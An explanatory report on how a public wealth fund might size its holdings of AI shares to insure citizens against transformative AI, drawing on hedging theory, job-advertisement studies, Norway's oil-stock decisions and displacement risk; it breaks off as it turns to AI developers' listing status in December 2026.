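# How a public wealth fund should invest if transformative AI arrives

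## Public wealth funds and transformative AI

A public wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund. It buys shares, bonds, property and other assets, and the state uses the returns for public purposes such as pensions or schools. Most writers call it a sovereign wealth fund, a name that the investment manager Andrew Rozanov coined in 2005. Texas started a fund for its public schools in 1854, and Kuwait started the oldest surviving national fund in 1953 to manage its oil money. Dixon, Schena and Capapé (2022) counted more than 90 such funds in *Sovereign Wealth Funds*, with total assets of over $9 trillion. Global SWF (2026), a firm that tracks state investors, put the total above $15 trillion at the start of 2026.

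A public wealth fund differs from a pension fund in that nobody outside the state has a claim on its money. The *Santiago Principles*, a voluntary code of October 2008 from the International Working Group of Sovereign Wealth Funds, a group of governments that own such funds, exclude pension funds for state employees and any assets that a state manages for individuals. Canada's national pension fund therefore doesn't count, because the money belongs to the workers who paid it in. France's pension reserve does count, because no saver owns any of it. This let the French government use some of it after the financial crisis to cover shortfalls elsewhere in social security.

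Public wealth funds usually get their money from oil, gas or minerals. This income eventually runs out, swings with world prices, and pushes up domestic prices and the currency if the government spends it all at once, so there are good reasons to invest it abroad. East Asian funds grew mostly out of foreign currency that governments accumulated through exports. Other states have used budget surpluses or the proceeds of selling state companies, as Australia did with its telephone company, Telstra. Several proposals from 2026 would also finance funds with shares handed over by AI companies.

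### Savings, stabilisation and strategic funds

A savings fund turns today's windfall into income for people decades from now. New Zealand's fund, which the government created in 2001 to help pay for future pensions, has a model portfolio of 80 percent shares and 20 percent bonds. Since it doesn't expect to pay anything out before the 2030s, it can also own forests, roads and other assets that are slow to sell. In March 2018 such assets made up 17 percent of the fund, according to the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds (IFSWF), the funds' association.

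A stabilisation fund is closer to a current account. It takes in money when the export price is high and pays it out when the price collapses, so it has to hold assets it can sell quickly. At the same date, Chile's stabilisation fund, which depends on the copper cycle, had 33.4 percent in short-term money-market assets, 55.2 percent in government bonds and only 8 percent in shares. It has paid out a lot since then. *Informe Ejecutivo Mensual a Abril de 2026* (2026), from Dipres, the Chilean budget office, reports that the fund has received $27.8 billion and paid out $28.3 billion since it began. The $3.9 billion left comes entirely from interest and investment gains.

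Strategic funds invest to build up the economy at home. Singapore's Temasek began in 1974 as a holding company for state firms and now invests around the world. Ireland's strategic fund began as a pension reserve, set up in 2001 and meant to stay untouched until 2025. But the portfolio lost 30 percent in the 2008 crisis, the government took €7 billion to rescue two banks, and by 2014 what remained had become a fund for Irish business and jobs. A label like "savings fund" describes what a government intends when it sets up the fund, and Dixon and colleagues warn that governments change.

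Of these, savings funds have the most at stake if AI remakes the economy, because they hold mostly shares and hold them for decades. Two of them come up throughout. Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, the largest fund of its kind in the world, invests the state's oil and gas revenue abroad for present and future generations. NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026) gives its value on 30 September 2026 as 22,014 billion kroner, about $2.3 trillion. The Alaska Permanent Fund has saved part of the state's mineral income since 1977, and it helps to pay for state services and gives residents a yearly dividend. It was worth $91.9 billion on 30 June 2026, according to Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026).

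### The vocabulary of a portfolio

A share is part ownership of a company. Someone who holds one of a firm's thousand shares owns a thousandth of the firm and gets a thousandth of any profit it pays out. A bond is a loan that can be bought and sold. For example, the buyer lends a government 100 today, collects 3 a year for ten years, and then gets the 100 back. Bond prices fall when interest rates rise. If new ten-year bonds start paying 4, nobody will give 100 for the old one that pays 3, so its price drops to about 92.

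Large funds rarely pick shares one by one. They start from a market-weighted index, in which each company counts in proportion to its market value. A 1 percent rise in a $4 trillion company therefore moves the index forty times as much as the same rise in a $100 billion company. The fund's owner sets an index as the benchmark, and managers may stray from it only a little. Norway's fund returned −0.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and Jornal Económico's *Noruega* (2026) put this at 0.18 points below its benchmark. The benchmark must therefore have lost about 0.3 percent, and the managers' choices account for the rest of the loss.

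Volatility measures how widely returns swing around their average, usually as the standard deviation of yearly returns. Shares with an average return of 6 percent and a volatility of 15 percent will return between −9 and +21 percent in roughly two years out of three. Investors demand a higher expected return for accepting these swings, and the extra return is called the risk premium. If safe government bonds yield 3 percent and investors expect 7 percent from shares, the premium is 4 percentage points.

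Diversification means spreading money so that one piece of bad luck cannot do much damage, as when a fund owns shipping firms as well as banks. How well it works depends on how closely the holdings move together. Take N equal holdings, each with volatility σ, and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them (0 if they move independently, 1 if they move in lockstep). The volatility of the whole is then

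σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

If a portfolio holds a hundred companies, each with 30 percent volatility and uncorrelated returns, its volatility is only 3 percent. If the correlation between their returns is 0.25, the portfolio's volatility is 15 percent, and adding another thousand companies barely reduces it.

A hedge is an asset someone holds because it pays off when something else they depend on does badly. For example, a state that depends on oil revenue might own airline shares, which do better when fuel is cheap. Economic Research Forum's *Optimal asset allocation for sovereign wealth funds* (2018) treats an oil state's whole portfolio as a hedge against a fall in the oil price. The same reasoning applies to a population that depends on wages.

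### What transformative AI would be, and where AI stands

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy about as much as industrialisation did, for instance by doing most paid work or multiplying the rate of growth. Economists more often write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes as systems that match or beat people at every kind of intellectual task. The two ideas overlap, but AGI describes what machines can do, while an investor cares about what happens to wages, profits and interest rates once firms use them.

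In December 2026 the economy still depends on paid human work, but AI systems now carry out long tasks on their own and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there. Korinek had identified the automation of AI research as an especially important sign that AGI was near. More than a billion people use AI.

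*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) reviews the evidence on AI and jobs and finds mixed results. Employment grew in European occupations exposed to AI but fell in American districts where firms adopted it, and chatbots had very small effects on pay and hours in their first years. Most of this research covers much weaker systems than today's, so it is a poor basis for predicting either gains or losses over the next ten years.

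### Why a state would want to own capital

The case for a fund starts with how the economy divides income. Wages go to people who work, and profits, rent and interest go to people who own assets. Most households own little, so nearly all their income comes from wages.

Korinek uses three production functions to explain why that channel could narrow. In the farming age, output was Y = A·F(T, L), where A stands for technology, T for land and L for labour. Land was scarce, and the population grew until people lived at subsistence. Industry replaced land with capital, K, giving Y = A·F(K, L). Capital could grow much faster than the workforce, so labour became the bottleneck, and in advanced countries average pay rose about twentyfold along with output. With AGI and capable robots, the equation becomes Y = A·F(K, L + M), where M is the work that machines do. The plus sign means that machines can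 substitute for workers. If an hour of machine work adds as much to output as an hour of human work, no employer will pay more for the person than for the machine, and the machine gets cheaper as more of them are built.

Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 60 goes to wages and 40 to owners of capital. AI then doubles output to 200, but the workers' share drops from 60 percent to 25 percent. Wages fall to 50 and capital income rises to 150, so people who live only on wages are a sixth poorer. They would have broken even if their share had fallen only to 30 percent. Suppose instead that a public fund had owned a fifth of all the capital from the beginning and paid its income to the wage earners. Their total income would have risen from 68 to 80.

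The weak point in Korinek's argument is the assumption that machines can perfectly substitute for workers. For clarity's sake, Korinek takes as given AGI and robots that can do any physical job, but past automation also created new tasks for people. Ruan cites modelling by Korinek and Suh in which wages rise, stagnate or collapse on the way to AGI, depending on the scenario. Ruan also cites Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, who show that automation can widen gaps in wealth because owners of capital collect more of the gain. A falling labour share is therefore a serious possibility rather than a forecast, and that is enough to justify thinking about insurance.

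A government could also provide this insurance without a fund, by taxing profits and sending out cheques. One argument for a fund is that multinational companies are hard to tax from any single country, whereas a shareholder gets a slice of their value wherever they book their profits. Dixon and colleagues count this among the things a state gains from a pension reserve. But a government that buys shares at the market price has to raise taxes, borrow or spend less elsewhere, and it gains only if the shares do better than whatever it gave up. Oil states largely avoid this problem because they own the oil in the ground. The 2026 proposals for companies to hand over shares attract people because they would avoid it too.

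### How transformative AI could upset an ordinary portfolio

An ordinary savings fund, roughly like New Zealand's, holds most of its money in a broad share index and the rest in bonds. That design is based on about a century in which growth was spread across thousands of companies, most of the large ones were listed on stock exchanges, and bonds usually made returns steadier.

Transformative AI could concentrate investment returns in a few companies. A market-weighted index would include those companies and give them more weight as their prices rose, which is an advantage over trying to pick winners. But the fund would then become a bet on one technology, even while holding thousands of companies. In the earlier example, if the hundred companies all came to depend on AI and their correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.6, the portfolio's volatility would rise from 15 to 23 percent even if the fund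 made no trades. Norway's fund already shows this pattern. *The fund* (2017), a page that Norges Bank Investment Management keeps up to date, lists the chip maker Nvidia as the largest of about 7,100 shareholdings, at 612 billion kroner.

The gains could also go to companies that the fund cannot buy. A firm can stay private through the years when its value grows fastest, and an index of listed shares misses that growth. Sovereign funds do buy into private companies, but usually late. Funds Society reports that only 3 percent of sovereign funds' investments go to companies before they become unicorns (private companies worth more than $1 billion). Competition may also pass some of the benefit to customers as lower prices, so that it never becomes profit.

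Korinek expects that if investors came to believe in AGI, shares of companies that stand to benefit would jump and interest rates might also rise, since people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save now. A ten-year bond that loses 8 percent of its value when rates rise from 3 to 4 percent would lose about a third if they rose to 8 percent. In the third quarter of 2026, Norway's fund lost 3.5 percent on its bonds while its shares gained 0.5 percent, according to The Jakarta Post's *Norway sovereign wealth fund loses over $30 billion in 3rd quarter* (2026). A quarter of rising rates is common and needs no AI to explain it, but it shows that bonds, which people think of as safe, can lose money while shares gain. A fund that sets its mix of shares and bonds from past returns has little basis for judging how large such losses could be.

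Growth could also stay ordinary, and today's AI shares could turn out to be overpriced. A fund has to account for all of these possibilities at once, on behalf of citizens who did not choose the portfolio and mostly cannot insure themselves. What should it own, and how should it pay out, when nobody knows whether transformative AI will come or who will profit if it does?

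## What citizens already stand to gain or lose from AI

The best portfolio for an investor depends on what they have outside it, including things they can't sell, such as future pay. Someone who works for a bank has reason to be wary of putting their savings into bank shares, because they could lose both their job and their savings in a banking crisis. A teacher with a secure salary can reasonably own more shares than a freelancer with the same savings. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Petroleum Wealth and Oil Price Exposure of Equity Sectors* (2017) applies the same reasoning to a country with oil in the ground.

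In most countries, citizens' largest asset outside the fund is their future pay. Their outside wealth is the value today, or present value, of that pay plus the taxes the treasury will collect on profits. Pay is counted before tax, so it already includes income tax. Outside wealth is usually many times larger than the fund, so if AI changes its value, citizens will feel that far more than anything that happens inside the fund. The fund's AI shares can offset the change or add to it, depending on which way wages and taxes move.

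### A rule for one basket of AI shares

Suppose the fund can buy only a safe asset and one basket of AI shares. The fund is worth F and citizens' other wealth is worth H, so citizens have F + H in all. Investors expect the basket to beat the safe asset by m a year, and its volatility is s. Citizens' risk aversion, or how much they dislike swings in their wealth, is g.

Ignore for a moment where the wealth sits, and let citizens put a share x of everything they have into the basket. They gain x·m in expected return and take on a variance of x²·s². A standard way to weigh the two is to maximise

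x·m − (g/2)·x²·s².

The gain grows in proportion to x and the penalty grows with its square, so the gain minus the penalty is largest where its derivative, m − g·x·s², is zero. This gives x = m/(g·s²). With m = 4 percent, s = 25 percent and g = 4, x is 0.04/(4 × 0.0625) = 0.16, so citizens want 16 percent of their total wealth to move with AI shares.

Some of it may do so already. Let b be the percentage by which outside wealth changes when the basket rises by 1 percent. Outside wealth then behaves as if it contained b·H of the basket. The fund adds w·F, where w is the weight of AI shares in the fund, and the two together should come to 16 percent of the total:

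w·F + b·H = x·(F + H).

Dividing by F and putting in the value of x gives the rule:

w = (m/(g·s²))·(1 + H/F) − b·(H/F).

Van den Bremer, van der Ploeg and Wills (2015), in *The Elephant in the Ground*, derived a version of this for oil states, with many risky assets instead of one and oil reserves as the outside wealth. They call the first term leverage demand, because a fund that has to take the risk for all of the nation's wealth may need to borrow. They call the second hedging demand, which offsets the risk exposure the outside wealth already provides.

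Suppose a fund is worth 100, citizens have another 400 in outside wealth, and they want 16 percent of the total, or 80, in AI shares. If b is −0.1 because AI's success hurts wages, their outside wealth acts like a debt of 40 in AI shares, so the fund has to own 120, which is 120 percent of its value. If b is +0.1 because AI's success raises tax revenue, citizens already have the equivalent of 40 in AI shares, and the fund needs to own only 40 more.

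If the basket rises by half, the fund in the first country gains 60 and outside wealth falls by 20. In the second country, the fund gains 20 and outside wealth rises by 20. Citizens end up 40 richer in both countries, and if the basket falls by half they end up 40 poorer in both. They therefore bear the same risk, even though the two funds look very different.

The second fund holds 40 percent in AI shares even though the country already profits from AI. Rearranging the rule as w = x + (x − b)·(H/F) shows why. A fund whose owners had no other wealth would hold 16 percent. Outside wealth raises that share whenever b is smaller than x, and here b is 0.1 and x is 0.16. The fund should hold less than 16 percent only if the country's outside wealth moved with AI shares by more than 0.16 for 1, and at b = 0.2 it should hold none.

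### Why nobody should read the weights literally

The expected return m is a guess. Here is what the rule gives for three guesses, with everything else as before:

| | m = 2% | m = 4% | m = 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = −0.1 | 80% | 120% | 160% |
| b = 0 | 40% | 80% | 120% |
| b = +0.1 | 0% | 40% | 80% |

Reasonable estimates of m could differ by more than this. AI shares might already be overpriced, in which case m could be zero or negative. They might be expensive because other investors want them as protection for their own wages, as *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) argues. If volatility, s, is 35 percent instead of 25, the weights for m = 4 percent drop from 120 and 40 percent to about 81 and 1 percent.

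The fund's size is another problem, because a small fund can't insure a whole country, however it invests. A newly founded fund might be worth only a fiftieth of outside wealth. With H/F at 50 and b at −0.1, the rule gives a weight of 1,316 percent.

Even the lower figure of 120 percent means borrowing 20 for every 100 in the fund, so a fall of five sixths in AI shares would wipe out the fund. The derivation leaves this out because it assumes ordinary volatility with no sudden crashes. Van den Bremer and colleagues raise similar concerns about their own oil rule. The ideal positions could exceed the size of the fund and become hard to sell, the correlations behind them shift over time, and a large fund would pay a lot to unwind them as the oil ran out.

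In every column of the table, the country that AI hurts should hold 80 points more in AI shares than the country that AI helps. That gap depends only on b and H/F, so it matters a great deal whether b is positive or negative.

### Estimating b

Norway had a much easier version of this problem with oil. Norges Bank Investment Management had monthly share returns going back to 1970, through several booms and collapses in the oil price. It found that oil and gas shares beat the rest of the market by about 0.4 percent for each 1 percent rise in the price of oil. It then split these movements into changes in the profits investors expected, which tend to last, and changes in the return they demanded for holding shares, which tend to fade. Most of the link to oil came through expected profits, so the link mattered to an investor with a horizon of decades.

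The same split would be essential for AI. AI shares could fall because investors everywhere have become nervous, which need not change wages, or because the technology has disappointed, in which case wages in threatened jobs might recover. Only the second kind of fall is informative about b, and there are very few years of data for telling the two apart. Outside wealth also has no market price, so its return has to be estimated with a model.

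*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to direct evidence. It uses records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models, to measure weekly growth in the use of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with outside tools. It then estimates each listed American company's exposure, meaning how strongly its shares moved with that growth, and matches 1,784 companies to 34.8 million job advertisements. Companies whose exposure was one standard deviation higher had 2.11 percent lower growth in advertisements over the next six months, and 3.20 percent lower over nine.

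A company's plans might drive both its share price and its hiring, so they also compared job advertisements before and after the September 2025 release of Claude Code 2.0, a much more capable coding agent. Before the release, exposure had no significant link to job advertisements. Afterwards, one standard deviation more exposure was associated with 4.73 percent lower growth in job advertisements over six months.

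This suggests a negative b, since the firms that investors expect to benefit from agents are advertising fewer jobs, but the evidence is far from enough to estimate its size. The study compares firms with other firms, so it can't show whether people found work elsewhere. Advertised wages didn't fall. The data on agents start only in January 2025, which is a short period for judging the value of forty years of pay.

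Another way to estimate b is to ask which occupations gain when AI spreads. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, linked share prices to occupations through the industries that employ them. Jobs that involve a lot of persuading and instructing had a more positive exposure to AI use, and jobs heavy in analysis had a more negative one. Existing measures of each occupation's exposure to AI explained less than 2 percent of this variation, so the two approaches rank jobs very differently. A higher share price also doesn't necessarily mean that workers gain, since a firm can be worth more because it expects to need fewer staff.

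The deepest problem is that b may change sign along the way. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) consider several futures in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. If AI remains a tool that people use, the share of income going to workers stabilises and wages grow with the economy. The same eventually happens if AI takes over some essential tasks but people still have to do the others. If AI can do every essential task, the workers' share falls towards zero and nearly all income goes to the owners of physical capital such as computers and robots. Wages might still rise if total output grows fast enough, but in Korinek's version, where machines replace workers perfectly, they can fall.

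A modest AI success could raise both share prices and wages, while a huge one could raise share prices but sharply reduce wages. A fund that estimated b while both were rising would get a positive number and buy too few AI shares for the future in which its citizens would need them most. This is the best argument for basing b on scenarios and giving recent data little weight.

### Three countries

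A country that hosts the leading AI companies, as the United States does, taxes their profits and the gains of many of their shareholders. A government that takes 20 percent of a company's profits is in much the same position as an owner of a fifth of the company, as long as the company doesn't move the profits abroad. This tends to raise b. But the country's workers face the same competition from AI as workers elsewhere.

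Suppose wages in a host country have a b of −0.1, and the treasury's claims on AI profits rise and fall one for one with the basket. For the whole country to reach b = +0.1, those claims would have to make up about 73 of the 400 in outside wealth, or 18 percent. If they made up 10 percent, b would be about +0.01 and the weight would be 76 percent. The +0.1 is an illustration, not an estimate, and this arithmetic suggests it is rather high. A host country's b may well be closer to zero than people assume.

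The second country imports its AI, and its residents live on wages. The September 2026 paper by Growiec and colleagues is the most useful here because it accounts for who owns the capital and the AI. Their formula for disposable income counts income from capital and AI only to the extent that residents own them, and the rest goes abroad. They treat the world as a whole as having no foreign owners, and a country behind the technological frontier as having many.

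In a made-up example, a country produces 100 before AI, of which 60 is wages and 40 is income from capital. Foreigners own a quarter of the capital, so residents receive 90. AI then raises output to 130, but wages drop to 45 and income from capital and AI rises to 85. Foreigners now receive half of that income, so residents receive 45 plus 42.5, or 87.5. Output has grown by 30 percent, while residents' income has fallen by almost 3 percent.

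Growiec and colleagues point out that measured inequality inside such a country can fall simply because the biggest incomes now appear in another country's statistics. They leave out the income a country earns from capital it owns abroad, which a public wealth fund with foreign AI shares would provide. So this is the country with the strongest case for a large holding, and the one for which b = −0.1 is most plausible. Cheap AI services would push b up, since an importer benefits from them without having built the models. If those benefits were large enough, b could be positive here too.

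They also consider an economy in which AI systems themselves control some of the income. This has the same effect on inequality among residents as foreign ownership, because residents don't receive the money in either case. For a fund, the two cases are very different, because AI shares insure people only if the companies' profits still reach their shareholders.

The third country depends on oil, and it is unclear whether AI would make oil more or less valuable. Data centres and faster growth need energy, while better batteries and cheaper solar power would reduce demand for oil. Past returns provide little evidence either way. Norges Bank Investment Management found that between 1994 and 2017, technology shares lagged the market by about 0.09 percent for each 1 percent rise in the oil price, but the link was too weak to distinguish from zero after adding more controls.

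If b is zero, the rule gives a weight of 80 percent for H = 4F. Suppose the state then pumps oil and saves the proceeds until the fund and the remaining outside wealth are worth 250 each. The right amount of AI shares is still 80, which is now only 32 percent of the fund. An oil state should therefore expect the share of risky assets in its fund to fall as the fund grows, even if its view of AI never changes. But its people also earn wages, so as the oil runs out, its position will become more like the second country's.

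A fund to which AI companies contribute their own shares is a special case in any of these countries, because its future income would move almost one for one with the basket.

### Whose outside wealth counts

The analysis so far treats a country as one person, but some citizens have only their wages and others own large amounts of AI stock. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite American estimates of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for shares in listed companies.

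Imagine a country of ten people with equal claims on a fund of 100. Nine are workers, each with outside wealth of 30 that has a b of −0.2. The tenth has outside wealth of 130, half of it in AI shares and the rest in things that AI doesn't affect. With the same x of 16 percent as before, each worker would want the fund to hold 124 percent in AI shares. The tenth already has far too much AI stock and would want the fund to bet heavily against it, with a holding of minus 426 percent. The rule gives 69 percent when applied to the country's total wealth, which is much less than the nine workers want.

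There is a decent argument for investing to suit the nine workers. The shareholder can sell some AI shares to reach the level of risk they want, but the workers can't sell their future wages, and most have too little money to buy much protection. A fund that invests based on the national average exposure to AI gives the most weight to people like the shareholder, who need its protection least.

On the other hand, a fund meant to support the state budget should consider the treasury's position, and the treasury taxes shareholders too. Parliament has to decide which purpose the fund serves before anyone can choose a value of b. If it doesn't, the managers will most likely invest as though the fund had no owners, and the rule will reduce to the weight that suits the fund alone.

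The stakes also differ among workers. In the job-advertisement data of Borri and colleagues, the drop after the release of Claude Code 2.0 was 4.54 percent for non-senior jobs and statistically insignificant for senior ones. Younger people therefore seem to have more at stake, and they also have more years of pay ahead. A savings fund holds money partly for people who haven't started work yet, and their outside wealth is nearly all future wages. This is a further reason for such a fund to lean towards the workers' b.

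### Norway's argument about oil shares

Norway has argued more seriously than any other country about adjusting a fund's investments for the wealth the country holds outside it. When van den Bremer and colleagues wrote, the fund was worth $840 billion, and Norway's proven oil and gas reserves were worth about twice as much at market prices, before extraction costs. The fund's management mandate didn't mention oil. Van den Bremer and colleagues argued that Norway should buy more shares in industries that do well when oil is cheap and bet against oil and gas shares. They cite simulations by Gintschel and Scherer in which using the fund to hedge the country's oil wealth halved Norway's exposure to the oil price.

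The full version was impractical, so they proposed a simpler one. If oil moves closely enough with the stock market, the fund should hold fewer shares while there is still oil in the ground, and buy more as it runs out. Oil seems not to have moved that closely with the market. Between 1970 and 2017, the correlation between the oil price and world share prices was only 3.7 percent. With the volatilities over that period, this gives a b of about 0.08 for the stock market as a whole, far too low to justify holding fewer shares. Norway instead decided to raise the fund's share allocation to 70 percent.

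In *Investment strategy for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2017), a letter to the finance ministry, Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, advised removing oil shares from the fund's benchmark. It put the state's future oil and gas revenue at around 4,000 billion kroner and the fund at about twice that. The state also owned most of Statoil, the national oil company. Together, the fund and the Statoil stake gave the state about double the exposure to oil shares that a global index would. Since oil shares had not earned significantly more than other shares, the fund would lose little by selling them. The bank valued the fund's oil shares at just over 300 billion kroner, or about 6 percent of the equity benchmark, and said its advice was not based on any view of where oil prices were heading.

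Norway's Ministry of Finance asked a group of experts under the economist Øystein Thøgersen whether the fund should keep its energy stocks, and in August 2018 they recommended keeping them. *Energy Stocks in the Government Pension Fund Global* (Norwegian Ministry of Finance, 2019) sets out their reasoning. Norway could bear the risk of a lower oil price well because it didn't spend oil money as it came in. It was also going to extract about 60 percent of its remaining reserves, by value, over the next decade or so. If the oil price fell permanently, selling the stocks would make up for only about 1 percent of the state's losses.

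A rough calculation gives the same answer. Oil cost about 500 kroner a barrel in November 2017, and the ministry had calculated that a permanent fall of 100 kroner would more than halve the value of future oil revenue, a loss of over 2,000 billion kroner. That fall is a fifth of the price, so oil shares would lag the market by about 8 percent. On 300 billion kroner of shares, that comes to 24 billion, or a little over 1 percent of the loss. The central bank was right about the direction, but a fund that only sells what it already owns can't offset a loss so much larger.

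In March 2019 the government chose a compromise in which the fund would drop only companies that explore for and produce oil, because the state's revenue depends on profits from exploration and production. The fund held 134 of them, worth about 70 billion kroner. Fouche and Solsvik reported for Reuters that the fund would keep integrated companies such as Shell and ExxonMobil, and that the state would keep its stake in Equinor, formerly Statoil. Parliament agreed in June.

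After the index provider, FTSE Russell, redrew its categories, the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Decision on the definition of upstream oil and gas companies* (2019) left only 95 companies on the list to be sold. They were worth about 54 billion kroner, or 0.8 percent of the equity benchmark. Nearly two years after the central bank proposed selling 300 billion kroner of shares, Norway had decided to sell less than a fifth of that amount gradually.

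A country that wanted protection against AI would have more room to act than Norway did, because it would be buying shares and could go well beyond the index weight. But it would have the same trouble defining the sector. The Norwegian ministry found that the energy sector contained more than 300 companies, and that some big oil firms had larger renewable businesses than the renewable energy specialists. AI is even harder to define, since the companies that build the most computing capacity also sell advertising, software and groceries.

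## Which AI gains a fund can buy

A fund that buys a company's shares gains only from the part of AI's success that becomes profit at that company, and a lot of the gains may go elsewhere. This could weaken the rule for a basket of AI shares, which relies on the fund being able to buy something that rises when AI succeeds.

Suppose a listed insurer uses AI to save 100 a year on handling claims. Its rivals do the same, and competition lowers prices, so customers get 60 of the 100. The insurer pays 20 to an AI developer and keeps 20 as profit. The developer spends 10 of its 20 on chips, electricity and data centres, gives its staff new shares worth 4, and has 6 left for its other owners. A fund that held every listed share in the world would collect the insurer's 20 and whatever profit the developer's listed suppliers made. It would get the developer's 6 only if the developer were listed too.

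| Who receives the gain | Can a fund buy a claim on it? |
|---|---|
| Listed companies, including most big chip makers and cloud providers | Yes, at the market price |
| Unlisted developers | Only by invitation, or indirectly through their listed shareholders |
| Founders and employees | Not until they sell |
| Companies that nobody has founded yet | No |
| Owners of land and energy | Partly, through listed companies or direct purchases |
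| Consumers, through lower prices | No, but citizens get this gain anyway |

Consumers may get by far the largest share of the gains. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001, and that consumers got most of the rest. That figure is an average for a period when rivals could often copy good ideas, so developers of advanced AI might keep more if their work is harder to copy.

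The early signs for AI are mixed. In *Can the Market Absorb Three Trillion-Dollar IPOs?*, the investor Kevin Gee (2026) notes that Anthropic cut the price of its Opus model by 67 percent in November 2025. He also estimates that running a freely downloadable model on one's own machines costs 70 to 500 times less than paying for a closed one. But Anthropic's revenue was about $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and according to reports at the time, it was on track for $10.9 billion and its first operating profit in the second.

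Founders and employees receive part of the gain as shares, which reduces the percentage of the company that other shareholders own. Gee puts OpenAI's share awards in 2025 at about 45 percent of its sales, or roughly $1.5 million per employee, and estimates that such grants would dilute public shareholders by 6 to 8 percent a year. At 7 percent, a fund that bought 1 percent of a company and bought no more would own about half a percent after ten years.

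A fund can invest indirectly in some unlisted AI developers by buying shares in listed companies that own stakes in them. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, so a fund that owned 1 percent of Microsoft indirectly owned about 0.27 percent of OpenAI. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, own stakes in Anthropic. But these stakes are a small part of the listed companies' value, so most of the fund's money would go into their other businesses.

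### Companies that do not exist yet

In 2020, an investor could have owned every listed share and a stake in every unlisted company without owning any of Anthropic, which was founded in 2021. According to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026), it was worth $1.58 trillion by 3 December 2026, nearly as much as Meta.

Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas (2012) built a theory of share returns around this problem in *Displacement Risk and Asset Returns*. In their model, innovation brings new products that compete with old ones. Existing firms get some of the new products, and the rest go to a new generation of inventors, who start their own firms. The economy grows, but older firms lose profits and older workers' skills lose value. Those who lose out would like to insure themselves by owning part of the future firms in advance, but they would need a contract with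 inventors who are still children or haven't been born, and nobody can write one.

The arithmetic is simple. Let total profits grow by a factor G, and let d be the share of those later profits that goes to companies founded in the meantime. For every 1 of profit they had at the start, today's owners end up with

G × (1 − d).

If total profits grow by a factor of G and new companies take a share d of them, today's owners receive G × (1 − d) times their current income. If profits double and new companies take 60 percent, that is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so today's owners lose a fifth of their income. Their income rises only if d is less than 1 − 1/G, which is 50 percent when profits double and 90 percent when they grow tenfold.

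A fund can't undo this by buying the new companies when they list. By then their price already includes the profits investors expect, so the fund earns an ordinary return from that day and nothing for the years before. It also has to raise the money, usually by selling some of its older shares.

In the model, investors can partly protect themselves by owning existing firms that are good at turning new ideas into products of their own, because these firms suffer less when innovation speeds up. Investors therefore pay more for their shares and accept a lower average return. Gârleanu and colleagues use this to explain why fast-growing companies with expensive shares have historically returned less than cheap, slow-growing ones. They also found differences in consumption between generations of American households that were large enough to support the theory. For a fund, this means that AI shares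 could be useful protection and still have a low expected return.

How much the argument matters depends on d, and nobody knows what d will be for AI. OpenAI was founded in 2015, Anthropic in 2021 and Elon Musk's xAI in 2023, so newcomers have clearly done well. But training the best models costs so much that OpenAI and Anthropic sold large stakes to established companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, which lowers d. Unlike private investors, a government can also pass a law that gives it a claim on companies founded later, which is part of the appeal of having AI companies hand over shares.

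### What earlier technologies did for investors

*The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* (Hobijn and Jovanovic, 2001) finds something like displacement in the history of computing. American listed companies were worth more than a year's GDP in 1972. By 1974 the ratio had dropped to 0.45, where it roughly stayed for a decade before climbing to more than 2 by 2000. The paper argues that investors realised in the early 1970s that computers would change business and that the big companies of the day weren't ready. Those companies' shares fell at once, but the firms that would make the best use of computers mostly didn't list until the 1980s or later.

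An oil embargo, high inflation and a recession, which all arrived in the same two years, could also explain the crash. Hobijn and Jovanovic reply that if oil had been the main cause, the industries that used the most energy should have fallen the most, but the industries that later invested heavily in computers did worse. This is decent evidence, but it comes from one episode and can't show how much of the fall was due to each cause.

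The recovery in the ratio of share values to GDP also greatly overstates how well holders of the 1972 index did. The ratio rises when new companies list, even if existing shareholders get no richer. Suppose the market grows from 100 to 300, and companies that listed along the way account for 150 of the 300. The original shares rose only from 100 to 150, and someone who held the index got roughly that return.

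Picking the winners has historically meant finding a small group of companies. *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* (Bessembinder 2018) covers about 25,300 companies whose shares traded in the United States between 1926 and 2016. Together they made their owners about $35 trillion richer than short-term government debt would have. The best 4 percent of the companies account for all of this gain, and 90 companies account for half. Four out of seven shares did worse over their lifetimes than short-term government debt.

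Someone who picked 50 of these companies at random would have had an 84 percent chance of missing all 90 of the biggest winners. A skilled investor may do better, but would have to do much better to overcome these odds. This strengthens the case for a broad index, which gives a fund a stake in every winner as soon as that company joins the index.

However, Bessembinder's figures start when a company's shares begin trading, and companies used to list much earlier in their growth. Amazon was worth about $438 million when it listed in 1997, and Google about $23 billion in 2004. Anthropic listed at well over a trillion dollars. Amazon's value later rose more than a thousandfold, and a company that starts at a trillion can't repeat that because there isn't enough wealth in the world. Index funds can still do well out of AI companies that list late, but they will miss the stage with the biggest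 multiples.

### Where the developers stand in December 2026

Any fund that tracks a global share index already owns part of Google DeepMind, through Alphabet, and part of Meta's AI work. Three other leading American developers grew as unlisted companies, and two of them listed in 2026.

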